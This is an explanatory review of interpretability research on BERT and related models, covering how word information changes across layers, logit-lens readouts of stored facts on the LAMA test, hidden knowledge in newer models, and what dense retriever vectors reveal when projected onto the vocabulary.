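In *Should You Mask 15% in Masked Language Modeling?*, Wettig and colleagues (2022) traced the recovery to the tokens that BERT is trained to predict but that are left unchanged in its input. They repeated Voita and colleagues' measurement on four models, trained with and without such tokens. All four lost information about the input at first, but only the models trained with unchanged tokens recovered it in the last few layers, and a model trained only on [MASK] replacements did not. Training with random replacements made models lose the information faster, presumably because they had learned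 that visible tokens can be wrong.

Those few unchanged tokens therefore train BERT to copy visible words at the top of the network. Models whose loss covers only masked positions, including diffusion models such as LLaDA, are not trained to do this.

#### Whether the two findings conflict

Kao and colleagues could read most input words from the middle of BERT, where Voita and colleagues' curve is lowest. The models differ in size and training data, but the difference in methods alone could explain the conflicting results. Voita and colleagues' clusters depend on the distances between whole vectors, and a word can be easy to decode even when it hardly affects those distances.

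Suppose each vector has two numbers. The first is 1 for "is" and −1 for "was", and the second is anywhere between −10 and 10, depending on the context. Sorting these vectors into two clusters separates them by the second number, where they differ most. Each cluster is then half "is" and half "was", so the mutual information between cluster and word is zero. But an output layer that uses only the first number identifies every word correctly. Using 10,000 clusters reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

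Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, found something similar in BERT-base. They estimated how strongly each input token influences a hidden state by calculating how much a small change in the token's embedding would alter that state. The token at the same position accounted for a median of 30.6% of the influence after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. Yet a linear map trained to turn the last layer's hidden states back into input embeddings identified 93% of the tokens. This task was easier than Kao and colleagues' because the map only had to pick the right token from those in the same text, 58 on average. Even so, the word evidently remains recoverable when most of the influence on the hidden state comes from other tokens.

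Brunner and colleagues' influence shares seem to conflict with Kobayashi and colleagues' finding that vectors are mostly preserved. Small amounts of mixing add up over 12 layers, but that doesn't explain a share as low as 30.6% after one layer. Kobayashi and colleagues object that gradient-based shares don't account for the size of the input vectors. The exact shares are therefore uncertain, but Brunner and colleagues' success in identifying the tokens doesn't depend on them.

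Brunner and colleagues also tested each map on layers it wasn't trained on. A map trained on the first layer identified fewer than 70% of tokens in layers 11 and 12. A map trained on the last layer identified 94% in those layers and did even better on most earlier ones. This may be why BERT-base's output layer, which training fits only to the last layer, can identify visible words in layers far below the last.

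So the findings don't contradict each other. Voita and colleagues' curve shows how strongly words determine which hidden states lie close together, and its dip doesn't mean the model has lost the information about the word. Their claim that the upper layers restore the word with information from other positions is less certain, because some or all of the information needed to restore it may have been in the vector all along.

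### Copying leaves little room for prediction

Given BERT's training, copying is usually the right answer. Suppose training scores a visible token $w$. Half of such tokens are unchanged and half are random replacements. Let $q$ be the probability of $w$ given the context alone, and $V$ the size of the vocabulary from which the replacements come. If all replacements are equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

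$$P(\text{unchanged} \mid w) = \frac{q}{q + 1/V}$$

With $V$ = 30,000, the probability that the token is unchanged is 99.99% for a word that the context makes 25% likely, and 99.7% for one that it makes 1% likely. The probability drops below one half only when the context makes the word less likely than one in 30,000. An ideal model would therefore copy nearly every word in ordinary text and replace only those that are extremely unlikely in context.

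In *BERT-based Lexical Substitution*, Zhou, Ge and colleagues (2019) used BERT to suggest replacements for a word in a sentence. When they left the word visible, about 99.99% of the probability at its position went to the word itself. Its logit must then be more than 9 above that of any other token, since $\ln(0.9999/0.0001)$ is about 9.2.

What remains of the list still isn't a prediction from context. In one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, a birthday gift of wine "is too strong to drink". These are the suggestions for "strong":

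| Input at the position | Suggestions |
|---|---|
| "strong" visible | stronger, strongly, hard, much |
| [MASK] | hot, thick, sweet, much |
| "strong" partly hidden | tough, powerful, potent, hard |

The first list contains "stronger" and "strongly", which don't fit the gap but appear because they resemble the visible word. An ideal model would give the same runners-up whether or not the word is visible, because if "strong" were a random replacement, it would carry no information about the original word and only the context could help. The words that remain after deleting the top word from a readout at a visible position are therefore partly words related to the visible one, rather than purely BERT's predictions from context.

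This influence helps in finding substitutes. Zhou and colleagues' first suggestion matched one from human annotators in 9.2% of cases with the word visible and 5.7% with it masked. To get the third list, they set 30% of the numbers in the word's embedding to zero, which raised the figure to 13.1%. Arefyev, Sheludko and colleagues (2022), in *Always Keep your Target in Mind*, also got clearly better substitutes when the word was visible, but they warn that the ranking becomes less reliable when that word takes nearly all the probability. They got better results from BERT than Zhou and colleagues had reported and couldn't reproduce Zhou and colleagues' full system, so the advantage of leaving the word visible is better established than the exact percentages.

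### Masked positions use directions of their own

The model has a different task at masked positions than at visible ones. Meng, Krishnan and colleagues (2023) report in *Representation Deficiency in Masked Language Modeling* that the hidden states at these positions also lie in partly different directions. They ran 5 million tokens through the 12-layer RoBERTa, once with 15% of the tokens masked and once with none, and compared how many directions the hidden states used at each layer.

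In practice, a large set of vectors always spreads at least slightly in every direction, so Meng and colleagues counted only the main ones. The effective rank is the smallest number of directions that together account for 90% of the total:

$$\mathrm{rank}_{0.9}(H) = \min\left\{k : \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i^2}{\sum_{i}\sigma_i^2} \geq 0.9\right\}$$

Each row of the matrix $H$ is a hidden state, and $\sigma_i^2$ is the total squared length of all the hidden states along the $i$-th direction, starting with the largest. Suppose there are four directions, A to D, and that masked states are as long as the others on average:

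| Text | A | B | C | D | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No masks | 80 | 15 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| 15% masked, masked states along A | 83 | 12.75 | 4.25 | 0 | 2 |
| 15% masked, masked states along D | 68 | 12.75 | 4.25 | 15 | 3 |
| 15% masked, masked states along C | 68 | 12.75 | 19.25 | 0 | 3 |

Without masks, A and B account for 95% of the total, so the effective rank is 2. If the masked states lie along A, which real words already use heavily, the rank stays at 2. If they lie along the unused direction D, it rises to 3.

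In RoBERTa, the effective rank was generally higher with masks than without, and the difference grew in deeper layers. The effective rank of the masked states alone also increased with depth. Meng and colleagues found a similar difference when they used BERT's original mixture of masks, random tokens and unchanged tokens.

They conclude that the model reserves some directions exclusively for [MASK], but the measurement supports a slightly weaker claim. In the last row of the table, real words use direction C a little, and masked states along C still raise the effective rank to 3. A higher effective rank with masks therefore shows that masked states make heavy use of directions that matter little for real words, but those directions needn't be exclusive to [MASK].

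#### The argument of the proof

Meng and colleagues also prove that some separation is unavoidable. Their proof starts with the masked states at the input, which all consist of the same [MASK] embedding plus a position vector and so differ in only a few directions. At the output, these states have to produce suitable probabilities for many different contexts, which takes many directions. The masked states must therefore gain directions as they pass through the network.

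Now assume the opposite of what the proof sets out to show, namely that at every layer each masked state is a weighted sum of the real words' hidden states. Let $R^l$ be the difference between the real words' states at layer $l$ and the closest set of vectors that are all identical. For a network made only of attention, Meng and colleagues derive the bound

$$\lVert R^{l} \rVert \leq 4\epsilon\,\lVert R^{l-1} \rVert^3$$

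where $\epsilon$ depends on the weights. If $4\epsilon$ is 1 and the difference starts at 0.5, it is at most 0.125 after one layer and 0.002 after two. All the real words' states then become nearly identical, and so do the masked states built from them. But masked states have to gain directions, so the assumption must be false, and at some layer they have a component that no combination of real words' states can supply.

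The proof has two weaknesses. The bound forces a collapse only if the difference is small to begin with. If the difference starts at 2, the bound allows it to grow to 8 and then 512. The proof also leaves out feed-forward networks and skip connections, and skip connections are known to prevent this kind of collapse. The contradiction therefore needn't arise in a real BERT.

A training experiment is better evidence that masks cause the difference. Meng and colleagues built a model, MAE-LM, whose main network never receives [MASK] tokens. A small additional network predicts the missing words during training, and users discard it afterwards. The difference in effective rank disappeared, and MAE-LM averaged 86.1 on a set of language tasks, compared with 85.2 for a RoBERTa they trained in the same setting.

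Other measurements also distinguish masked positions from visible ones. At a masked position, information about the word has to come from other positions because the word isn't in the input. Voita and colleagues plotted hidden states of "is", "are", "was" and "were" with some occurrences masked. After the first layer the masked ones formed a separate group, and in later layers they separated according to the word. Kobayashi and colleagues found that in BERT-base's middle and deep layers, the context's share was 19 to 30% at masked positions, versus 15 to 20% overall.

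#### Why scores don't carry over

A high score at visible words therefore does not guarantee a good readout at masked positions. By layer 3 of the 12-layer BERT, the readout returned nearly the whole review sentence. At the same depth in Aoyama and Schneider's examples, it gave "to" for the masked word "us" and "own" for the masked word "garage".

The same caution applies to learned translators, since one fitted by regression at visible positions may mishandle masked states. The regression can't determine how to map directions that are nearly absent from its training vectors. Din and colleagues avoided this problem by fitting their matrices only at masked positions. Averages over all positions can also mislead, because visible words dominate them. If 15% of tokens are masked, a layer that recovers 90% of the visible words and only 10% of the masked ones still scores 78% overall.

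## Can stored facts be read from intermediate layers?

BERT can correctly complete "The capital of Alabama is [MASK]" only by using what it learned in training and stored in its weights, because the sentence doesn't contain the answer, "Montgomery". Petroni and colleagues built a test called LAMA (LAnguage Model Analysis) from such sentences and scored the final output of BERT and other models. Wallat and colleagues (2020, extended in 2021) then applied the test to every layer of BERT and found that some facts predicted correctly at intermediate layers are wrong in the final output.

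### The LAMA test

LAMA has four sets of facts, all with single-token answers:

| Set | Content | Number of facts | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google-RE | Birthplaces, birth dates and places of death | 5,527 | Eyolf Kleven was born in [MASK]. | Copenhagen |
| T-REx | 41 relations from the database Wikidata | 34,039 | The capital of Germany is [MASK]. | Berlin |
| ConceptNet | Common sense | 11,458 | Rocks are [MASK]. | solid |
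| SQuAD | Questions about Wikipedia articles, rewritten as gaps | 305 | Nathan Alterman was a [MASK]. | poet |

For Google-RE and T-REx, Petroni and colleagues wrote one template per relation, such as "[S] was born in [O]", and filled in the names. An answer counts as correct if the model ranks the right token first. BERT-base was correct on 9.8% of Google-RE, 31.1% of T-REx, 15.6% of ConceptNet and 14.1% of SQuAD.

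### An output layer for every layer

Wallat and colleagues froze the weights of BERT-base and trained a separate output layer for each of its 12 layers. Each output layer starts as a copy of BERT's own and is then trained to fill gaps in Wikipedia passages with 15% of the tokens masked. It has about 24 million parameters, nearly all in the matrix that converts a hidden vector into scores for the 30,522 tokens in the vocabulary.

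Accuracy on LAMA rose with every layer, slowly at first and steeply after layer 8. Each layer had its own output layer, so the low early scores are harder to attribute to a mismatch between hidden states and output layer than scores from the unchanged output layer. The pattern varied by relation. BERT could name official languages only in its last two layers and could not identify which countries have diplomatic relations at any layer. For about six of the 41 relations in T-REx, accuracy nearly doubled in the last layer, but for "member of" it fell in the last layers.

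The best-known case is "Rocky Balboa was born in [MASK]." At layer 10 the top word is "Philadelphia", which is correct for the fictional boxer, but by the last layer it has dropped to rank 26. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability methods for non-experts, warns users of the logit lens that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10. Still, rank 26 is in the top 0.1% of the 30,522-token vocabulary.

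### How many facts are missing from the last layer?

Wallat and colleagues give four answers, 17–60%, about 24%, 18% and 33%, without always saying what they divide by what. All four compare the facts that the last layer gets right with the facts that at least one layer gets right. The 2020 paper lists both scores for BERT-base, and the last two columns below follow from them:

| Set | Right at the last layer | Right at any layer | Share of any-layer facts missing at the end | Gain over the last layer |
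|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google-RE | 10% | 15% | 33% | 50% |
| T-REx | 29% | 34% | 15% | 17% |
| ConceptNet | 15% | 21% | 29% | 40% |
| SQuAD | 13% | 20% | 35% | 54% |

- **33%** is the paper's approximate figure for the three sets other than T-REx. It is a share of the facts that any layer gets right, and the table gives 29% to 35%.
- **18%** is the figure for T-REx. It is closer to the gain over the last layer (17%) than to the missing share (15%), so the paper may have switched denominators, though the published scores are too rounded to be sure.
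- **About 24%** is an average. Averaging the four missing shares in the table gives 28%, and averaging the scores before dividing gives 26%.
- **17–60%** is the range in the abstract. It may be the gain over the last layer, which runs from 17% to 54% in the table. It may also include fine-tuned models, in which the missing share reaches 67%.

For about 7% of the relations in T-REx (three of 41), some earlier layer was significantly more accurate than the last. For nearly all the others, no earlier layer was significantly better, so the last layer is the best choice if all facts must be read from one layer. The additional facts are spread over different layers.

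### Twelve chances to be right

Counting a fact as known if any layer gets it right gives the model 12 attempts. Suppose each layer guessed independently and was right 5% of the time. The chance of at least one hit would be

$$1 - 0.95^{12} \approx 0.46$$

so the model would score 46% even though no layer did better than 5%. Real layers are far from independent, because each hidden state keeps much of the one before, and 12 identical layers would gain nothing from the extra attempts. The true inflation is therefore smaller, but it isn't zero. Training 12 output layers separately may even add to it, since each makes some mistakes of its own.

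One of Petroni and colleagues' examples shows how a lucky hit can arise. For "Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was born in [MASK].", the 24-layer BERT assigns about 17% each to Rome and Florence and 15% to Naples. Rome is listed first, but the correct answer is Florence. When candidates are this close, small changes between layers can reorder them, and the any-layer count marks the fact as correct if Florence ranks first at even one layer, no matter how many layers rank Rome first.

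A user couldn't achieve the any-layer score, because choosing the right layer for each fact requires knowing the answer. In a more extreme case, *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) drew 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 factual questions from three left-to-right models. At least one answer was correct for 44% of the questions, but the best method for selecting an answer was right on only 24%. Random samples are much more independent of one another than layers are, so BERT's any-layer score should be less inflated.

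The usual safeguard is to choose the layer on one set of facts and score it on another. For BERT-base, this would nearly always select the last layer, and most of the extra facts would disappear. That would be too strict if different facts really are easiest to read at different layers. A fairer control would keep the any-layer count but swap the answers, for example by scoring the 12 readouts for Eyolf Kleven against the birthplace of someone else in the set. Any hits would be due to chance, and one could subtract them. Wallat and colleagues report no such control, so the five extra facts per hundred on T-REx are an upper estimate of what the last layer loses.

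### Guessing from names and common answers

A correct answer at a single layer may also be a guess. Petroni and colleagues calculated that a system that always gives the most frequent answer for a relation would score 22% on T-REx, compared with 31% for BERT-base. For many-to-many relations, where a subject can have several answers and an answer can fit several subjects, the scores are 22% and 25%. The evidence for stored facts is much clearer for the two one-to-one relations, such as capitals, where the most frequent answer is right less than 2% of the time and BERT-base is right 68% of the time.

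BERT can also take hints from the subject's name. The name alone is enough to complete "London Jazz Festival is located in [MASK].", and Wallat and colleagues cite earlier work showing that BERT tends to predict that people with French-sounding names are French. "Philadelphia" may be a similar case. Texts about Rocky Balboa often mention the city, so a layer that only associates the two could produce it after "was born in" without representing where he was born. Petroni and colleagues raise the same possibility for BERT's correct answers in general. If it applies here, the last two layers dropped an association that happened to be right.

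### Sensitivity to wording

Using a single template per relation makes the results depend on its wording. Petroni and colleagues found that other templates did better or worse for some relations, and they regard their scores as a lower bound on the facts a model stores. This does not necessarily follow, because better templates can help BERT guess answers as well as recall stored facts. AutoPrompt, an automatic search that Wallat and colleagues describe, turned "The native language of Bjork is [MASK]." into "Bjorkneau optionally fluent!? traditional [MASK]." Such templates get more correct answers out of BERT than handwritten ones, but because known answers guide the search, it may also find wordings that favour common answers.

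Irrelevant words can do the opposite. *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (2019) put a misleading word in front of sentences that the 24-layer BERT had completed correctly, as in "Talk? Birds can [MASK]." This can displace a correct answer, as the paper's subtitle, *Birds Can Talk, But Cannot Fly*, indicates.

The loss between layers 10 and 12 occurred in one sentence about Rocky Balboa, and another wording, such as "Rocky Balboa comes from [MASK].", might give a different result. The case for a lost fact would be stronger if layer 10 were right and layer 12 wrong across several wordings. Luck would also be a less likely explanation, because a chance hit is unlikely to recur at the same layer every time.

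### What the trained output layers may have learned

The 12 output layers, like any learned translator, might supply some of the answers themselves. They were trained on about two million tokens of Wikipedia text, and many of the facts in LAMA also come from Wikipedia.

The output layers probably didn't learn many facts from this training. Masking 15% of two million tokens gives roughly 300,000 masked positions per pass, and few of them concern any particular fact. The output layers for the early part of the network had the same training, yet their scores were low. If output layers could supply facts on their own, these early ones should have scored higher, at least where information about the subject and relation had already reached the masked position.

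An output layer could more easily learn that "born in" should be followed by a city, and that London is a better guess than Copenhagen. One could measure this contribution by training the same output layers on a BERT with random weights, which mixes the words of the sentence but has learned no facts. The output layers' initial weights may also matter. The 2020 paper reports worse results in the last few layers when the output layers started from random weights, but the 2021 version reports no significant difference.

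### What happens to facts after fine-tuning?

Fine-tuning is further training on a specific task. Wallat and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to answer questions by marking the answer in a passage from SQuAD, and to rank passages from the search collection MS MARCO by relevance to a query. They also trained other versions further on filling gaps in text from either SQuAD or MS MARCO.

Question answering trains the last hidden states for a different output, so BERT's original output layer might fail to read a fact that is still there. Wallat and colleagues therefore trained a new output layer for every layer of every model. They called a fact forgotten if BERT got it right at some layer and the fine-tuned model at none, and newly learned if the fine-tuned model got it right at some layer and BERT at none. The table gives both as a percentage of the facts BERT got right, averaged over the four sets.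 The last column is the loss on ordinary gap-filling, where lower is better.

| Model | Forgotten | Newly learned | Gap-filling loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original BERT | | | 2.12 |
| Question answering, SQuAD 1.1 | 55% | 16% | 2.93 |
| Question answering, SQuAD 2 | 53% | 19% | 2.78 |
| Gap-filling, SQuAD | 24% | 22% | 1.76 |
| Passage ranking, MS MARCO | 35% | 17% | 2.06 |
| Gap-filling, MS MARCO | 42% | 31% | 1.93 |

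Models lost more facts after training on question answering than after training on ranking, and the difference was larger at the last layer. Accuracy on T-REx at that layer fell from 29% to 6% or 10% after question answering, but only to 23% after ranking. The two tasks used different texts, so a fairer comparison is with gap-filling on the same text. On SQuAD, the loss after question answering was more than twice the loss after gap-filling, while on MS MARCO the loss after ranking was somewhat smaller than after gap-filling. Wallat and colleagues suggest that ranking requires knowing how concepts are related, whereas a model can mark an answer in a passage without knowing it beforehand.

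Even with new output layers, it isn't fully clear whether a model has forgotten a fact or still stores it in a form that the layers can't read. The question-answering models became worse at filling gaps of any kind, which may account for some of the missing facts. This doesn't explain the results for the ranking model, which fills ordinary gaps slightly better than BERT but no longer produces about a third of the facts. Its weights may still store them, because ranking never requires the model to bring a fact to a masked position, and it may have stopped doing so.

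The "newly learned" facts show how much the any-layer count can fluctuate. On Google-RE, the first question-answering model gained about 230 facts, or 28% of the number BERT had. But when Wallat and colleagues searched the SQuAD passages for each fact's subject and answer, they found only 0.51% of Google-RE, or about 28 facts. Most of the gains therefore can't have come from the training text. They were probably near ties like Conti's birthplace, where a small change in the model put the right word first at some layer. Similar changes must have pushed other right words out of first place, so the "forgotten" column is inflated too. Training two sets of output layers on the same unchanged BERT would show how large this effect is.

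Another reason for some caution about the figures for the gap-filling models is that the two papers' results differ. In the 2020 paper, the version trained on SQuAD got 23% of T-REx right at any layer, far below BERT's 34%. But the 2021 figures for the same set, 21% forgotten and 19% learned, imply almost no net loss. The papers' results for question answering and ranking mostly agree.

Wallat and colleagues also tested whether BERT could store more facts by training it on the LAMA sentences, one set after another. After ten passes it recalled 87% to 99% of each set, but its loss on ordinary text had risen by 156%. They take this as a sign of limited capacity. The experiment doesn't settle the question, because ten passes over short, uniform sentences might damage a model's general ability to fill in missing words even if it had spare capacity.

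### Hidden facts in newer models

Research from 2025 and 2026 asks the same question about left-to-right models. *Inside-Out* gives the most explicit definition. Take all plausible answers to a question, pair each correct answer with each incorrect one, and score every answer with some method that uses the model. The model's knowledge of the fact, according to that method, is

$$K = \frac{\text{pairs in which the correct answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

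A model has hidden knowledge if a method that uses its hidden states gives a higher average $K$ than any method that uses only its output probabilities. When asked who makes the Volvo B58, a bus, Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76%, presumably because BMW has an engine called B58. Ranking the candidate answers by output probability gave $K = 3/8$. A linear classifier applied to the model's hidden states ranked both correct answers, "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo", above all four wrong ones, so $K = 1$.

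Across three models and four relations, Gekhman and colleagues found that the classifier's average $K$ was 40% higher in relative terms than the best output-based score. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama 3 8B. In about 9% of questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. The researchers trained the classifier on other facts and chose its layer on a separate set of questions, so this result avoids the any-layer problem. But the classifier only had to recognise the right answer among the candidates it was given. A readout has the harder task of ranking the right word first among all tokens, so these results don't imply that a readout from any layer would have shown "Volvo".

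Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, argue that much supposedly hidden knowledge is already visible in the output scores. They asked Qwen3-0.6B, a small model, whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises, and it answered yes every time. A classifier on its hidden states ranked a valid conclusion above an invalid one 96% of the time, but the difference between the model's own logits for "YES" and "NO" also did so 89% of the time. The answer never changed because the logits were strongly biased towards "YES". Correcting this bias with a single number, fitted on other problems, raised accuracy from 50% to 81%.

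Their test concerned logic, but with BERT, too, one should look further down the final list before calling a fact lost. On T-REx, Petroni and colleagues found the correct answer among BERT's top ten words about 60% of the time and among its top 100 about 80%. Many of the facts that Wallat and colleagues found only at earlier layers may still rank fairly high in the final list, as "Philadelphia" does.

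*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) draws a similar distinction without looking inside any model. It counts a fact as stored if the model can supply it in its original Wikipedia context, and as known if the model can also answer four questions about it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro stored 95% to 98% of 2,150 facts, but without reasoning first they failed to recall about a quarter to a third. Some of this gap comes from the definitions, because a fact counts as stored if the model succeeds on either of two tasks, but as known only if it answers all four questions. A model with an independent 80% chance of success on each task and question would pass the first test 96% of the time and the second 41%.

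That can't explain why rare facts did worse, since the same definitions applied to rare and popular ones. Gemini 3 Pro stored 94.5% of the facts from little-read pages but recalled only 63% of those it stored. For popular pages, it stored 99.5% and recalled 85% of those. Wording made no significant difference in any of the 13 models, so BERT's sensitivity to templates may not carry over to newer models. Calderon and colleagues suggest that the right prompt may draw out knowledge that seems accessible only from a model's internals.

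#### Right in English, wrong in Chinese

The closest parallel to "Philadelphia" comes from multilingual models. In *Lost in Multilinguality*, Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025) asked LLaMA2-7B in Chinese for the capital of Canada. The logit lens showed "Ottawa" in English in the middle layers, but the model answered with the Chinese word for Toronto. On average, when the model answered wrongly, the correct answer rose in the middle layers and the wrong one overtook it near the end, as the model switched to the language of the question. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) found cases in which the English answer was already wrong, but also cases in which a correct English answer became wrong in the target language. *PolyFact* (2026) reports the same failure and reduced it by using reinforcement learning to make answers consistent across languages.

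Wang and colleagues bypassed the last layers instead of only reading from intermediate ones. For each language, they fitted a linear map on 25 correctly answered examples per relation and used it to skip from layer 30 of LLaMA2's 32 layers to the end. Average accuracy rose from 71.5% to 76.1%. In BLOOM-560M, skipping from layer 21 of 24 raised it from 43.2% to 51.7%. Unlike an any-layer count, these figures measure answers the model can actually give, using one fixed layer per model. The map may have learned which answers are common for each relation, although fine-tuning on the same number of examples raised LLaMA2's accuracy by less than a percentage point and lowered BLOOM's.

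BERT-base was trained only on English, so a failed language switch can't explain why "Philadelphia" fell to rank 26. But the bypass could be tested on BERT by fitting a map from layer 10 to layer 12 on some of the LAMA facts and checking whether the model then gets more of the other facts right.

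## What does a vector for a whole text say when it is projected onto the vocabulary?

Search systems often represent a whole text by a single vector. If the vector comes from BERT, the model's output layer can turn it into a ranked list of words, as it can with a hidden state. The list can't be a prediction for a masked word, because the vector represents the whole text.

### Searching with vectors

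Traditional search engines match words. BM25, the standard formula, scores a passage by the query words it contains and gives rare words more weight. It can't match "judges" with "justices". Dense retrieval compares vectors instead. One network turns the query $q$ into a vector $e_q$, another turns each passage $p$ into a vector $e_p$, and the passages with the largest dot product $e_q \cdot e_p$ are ranked first.

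In DPR, a well-known dense retriever, both networks start as copies of BERT-base, and the vector is the last hidden state of the classification token at the front of the text. Training gives the networks a question with one correct passage $p^+$ and several wrong ones $p^-$, and minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{e^{s(q,p^+)}}{e^{s(q,p^+)} + \sum_{p^-} e^{s(q,p^-)}}$$

where $s$ is the dot product. This is called contrastive training, and it never uses BERT's output layer.

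In *What Are You Token About?*, Ram, Bezalel and colleagues (2022) passed DPR's vectors through BERT's output layer without further training. There was good reason to expect nonsense, because retrieval training had changed the network but not the output layer, and BERT had never learned to decode a vector for a whole text. The retrieval loss doesn't keep the vectors readable either, since it depends only on dot products. Applying the same rotation $R$ to all question and passage vectors could make the token lists meaningless, but it would leave every dot product unchanged, since $(Re_q)\cdot(Re_p) = e_q \cdot e_p$.

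### What DPR's lists contain

The lists were easy to interpret. Ram and colleagues tested them on Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries with matching Wikipedia passages. They looked at the words that a question shares with its passage, leaving out punctuation and very common words. The question's top 20 contained 63% of these shared words and the passage's top 20 contained 53%, compared with 16% and 8% for BERT before retrieval training. For 71% of the questions, the first word on the question's list appeared in both texts.

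The vectors may stay readable because training starts from BERT and nothing in training favors rotating them. BERT also already has directions for the words a question shares with its passage, so using those directions is an easy way to make the two vectors similar.

A passage contains many more words than any one question about it. Ram and colleagues therefore checked which of them rank highest, using the mean reciprocal rank. A word in first place scores 1, one in second place 1/2 and one in tenth place 1/10. These are the averages for the passages' lists:

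| Words | DPR | BERT before retrieval training |
|---|---|---|
| In the passage | 3.0% | 0.5% |
| In the question | 17.3% | 1.0% |
| In both | 26.1% | 1.4% |

Before retrieval training, shared words already scored almost three times as high as passage words in general, and afterwards they scored almost nine times as high. Ram and colleagues conclude that the passage network learns to predict which words questions will use. A simpler explanation also fits the results, that the list reflects the passage's topic and people mostly ask about the topic. Telling these explanations apart would require comparing the shared words with words that are just as rare and prominent in the passage but that nobody asked about.

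### Words that the question doesn't contain

For the question "How many judges currently serve on the Supreme court?", DPR's list includes "justices", the usual word for these judges, and "nine", the correct answer. Adding useful words to a query is called query expansion. Ram and colleagues counted a word as expansion if it was on the question's list and in the correct passage but not in the question. By this count, almost 14% of the top five words on the questions' lists were expansion.

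Here are the first eight words for three other questions:

| Question | Start of the question's list | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| where do the great lakes meet the ocean | lakes, lake, shore, ocean, confluence, river, water, north | the Saint Lawrence River |
| southern soul was considered the sound of what independent record label | southern, music, label, soul, motown, blues, nashville, vinyl | Motown |
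| who sings does he love me with reba | duet, song, love, music, solo, re, he, motown | Linda Davis |

Ram and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned some answers beforehand, either from BERT's original training or from similar questions in DPR's training data. The second source is quite possible, since DPR was trained on Natural Questions. But "motown" is also on the list for the third question, where it is wrong, so it may be on the second question's list just because that question is about American music. "Nine" is harder to explain this way, though it could simply be associated with the Supreme Court, as "Philadelphia" may be with Rocky Balboa. Counting how often an answer appears on the lists of other questions about the same subject could help measure how much of this is association.

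### When a name drops out

DPR fails on some very simple questions. Given the question "Where was Michael Jack born?", it doesn't retrieve the passage with the answer, even though the passage's title contains his name. When the passage's vector is projected onto the vocabulary, "Michael" ranks low. Ram and colleagues call this token amnesia.

To find out whether it accompanies search errors in general, they selected questions for which BM25 found a correct passage among its first five results. Such a passage necessarily shares important words with the question. For each passage, they noted the rank of the lowest-ranked shared word on the passage's list. This rank was typically much better when DPR also put the passage in its first five results than when DPR missed it. The trend was the same for the questions' lists and in a second collection, EntityQuestions, which contains simple questions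 about people, places and things.

This is a correlation, and a common cause could explain it. For example, if a name was rare in BERT's training data, the network may represent it poorly, which could both lower the name's rank on the list and worsen the search results.

#### Adding the words back

Ram and colleagues then tried to repair the vectors. For each token $t$ in the vocabulary they searched for a vector $s_t$ that makes the output layer rank $t$ first, and stopped once the layer gave $t$ a probability of about 90%. BERT's own embedding of the token wouldn't necessarily do this, because the output layer transforms a vector before comparing it with the embeddings. They also rescaled the new vectors with a standard procedure called whitening, which removes correlations between dimensions. A text $x$ with $n$ tokens then gets the vector

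$$e'_x = e_x + \lambda\,u_x, \qquad u_x = \frac{e^{\mathrm{lex}}_x}{\lVert e^{\mathrm{lex}}_x \rVert}, \qquad e^{\mathrm{lex}}_x = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_{x_i}\,s_{x_i}$$

where $w_{x_i}$ is larger for rarer tokens and $\lambda$ sets how much word information to add. Questions and passages both get this treatment, and the networks stay unchanged.

The main test was BEIR, a benchmark of 18 search collections, scored by how well the first ten results are ranked. The second column of scores gives the share of questions in EntityQuestions that have a correct passage among the first 20 results.

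| Retriever | BEIR, before → after | EntityQuestions, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| DPR | 21.4% → 26.4% | 49.7% → 65.4% |
| Spider | 27.4% → 29.5% | 66.3% → 68.9% |
| S-MPNet | 43.1% → 44.1% | 57.6% → 68.5% |
| BM25 | 42.9% | 71.4% |

S-MPNet was the best model of its size at the time, so its one-point gain attracted the most interest. More than half of that gain comes from one collection, ArguAna, where the score rose from 39.6% to 49.2%. Without ArguAna, the average gain is about half a point. The repair also made some results worse. DPR lost 1.5 points on Natural Questions, the collection it was trained on, and Spider lost 3.8 points on SciFact, a collection of scientific claims.

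#### What the repair proves

Multiplying out the new similarity score makes it clearer why the repair works:

$$e'_q \cdot e'_p = e_q \cdot e_p + \lambda\,(e_q \cdot u_p + u_q \cdot e_p) + \lambda^2\,u_q \cdot u_p$$

The first term is the old score. The last term depends only on which tokens the two texts contain. If the vectors for different tokens are nearly at right angles, that term is larger mainly when the texts share tokens, especially rare ones, much as in BM25. The repair therefore adds a keyword search to the dense one. This would help with names even if the readout were unrelated to the original errors.

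An experiment with simpler token vectors supports this explanation. When Ram and colleagues replaced the specially constructed $s_t$ with BERT's ordinary embeddings, DPR's score on the EntityQuestions development set still rose from 50.4% to 61.8%, compared with 65.2% for the full method. About three quarters of the gain didn't require the output layer. The remaining 3.4 points suggest that directions the output layer can read are also useful for search.

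So the repair shows that these retrievers were missing word information they could have used. But the method adds every word of a text, including those already ranked at the top, so it doesn't show that the search failed because "michael" ranked low. A stricter causal test would add only the missing name and compare the result with adding an equally rare but unrelated word.

### Retrievers that search with the word list itself

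SPLADE, a family of retrievers from 2021 onwards, makes the output layer part of the search. It applies the layer at every position of a text and gives each token $j$ in the vocabulary the weight

$$w_j = \max_i\, \log\big(1 + \mathrm{ReLU}(z_{ij})\big)$$

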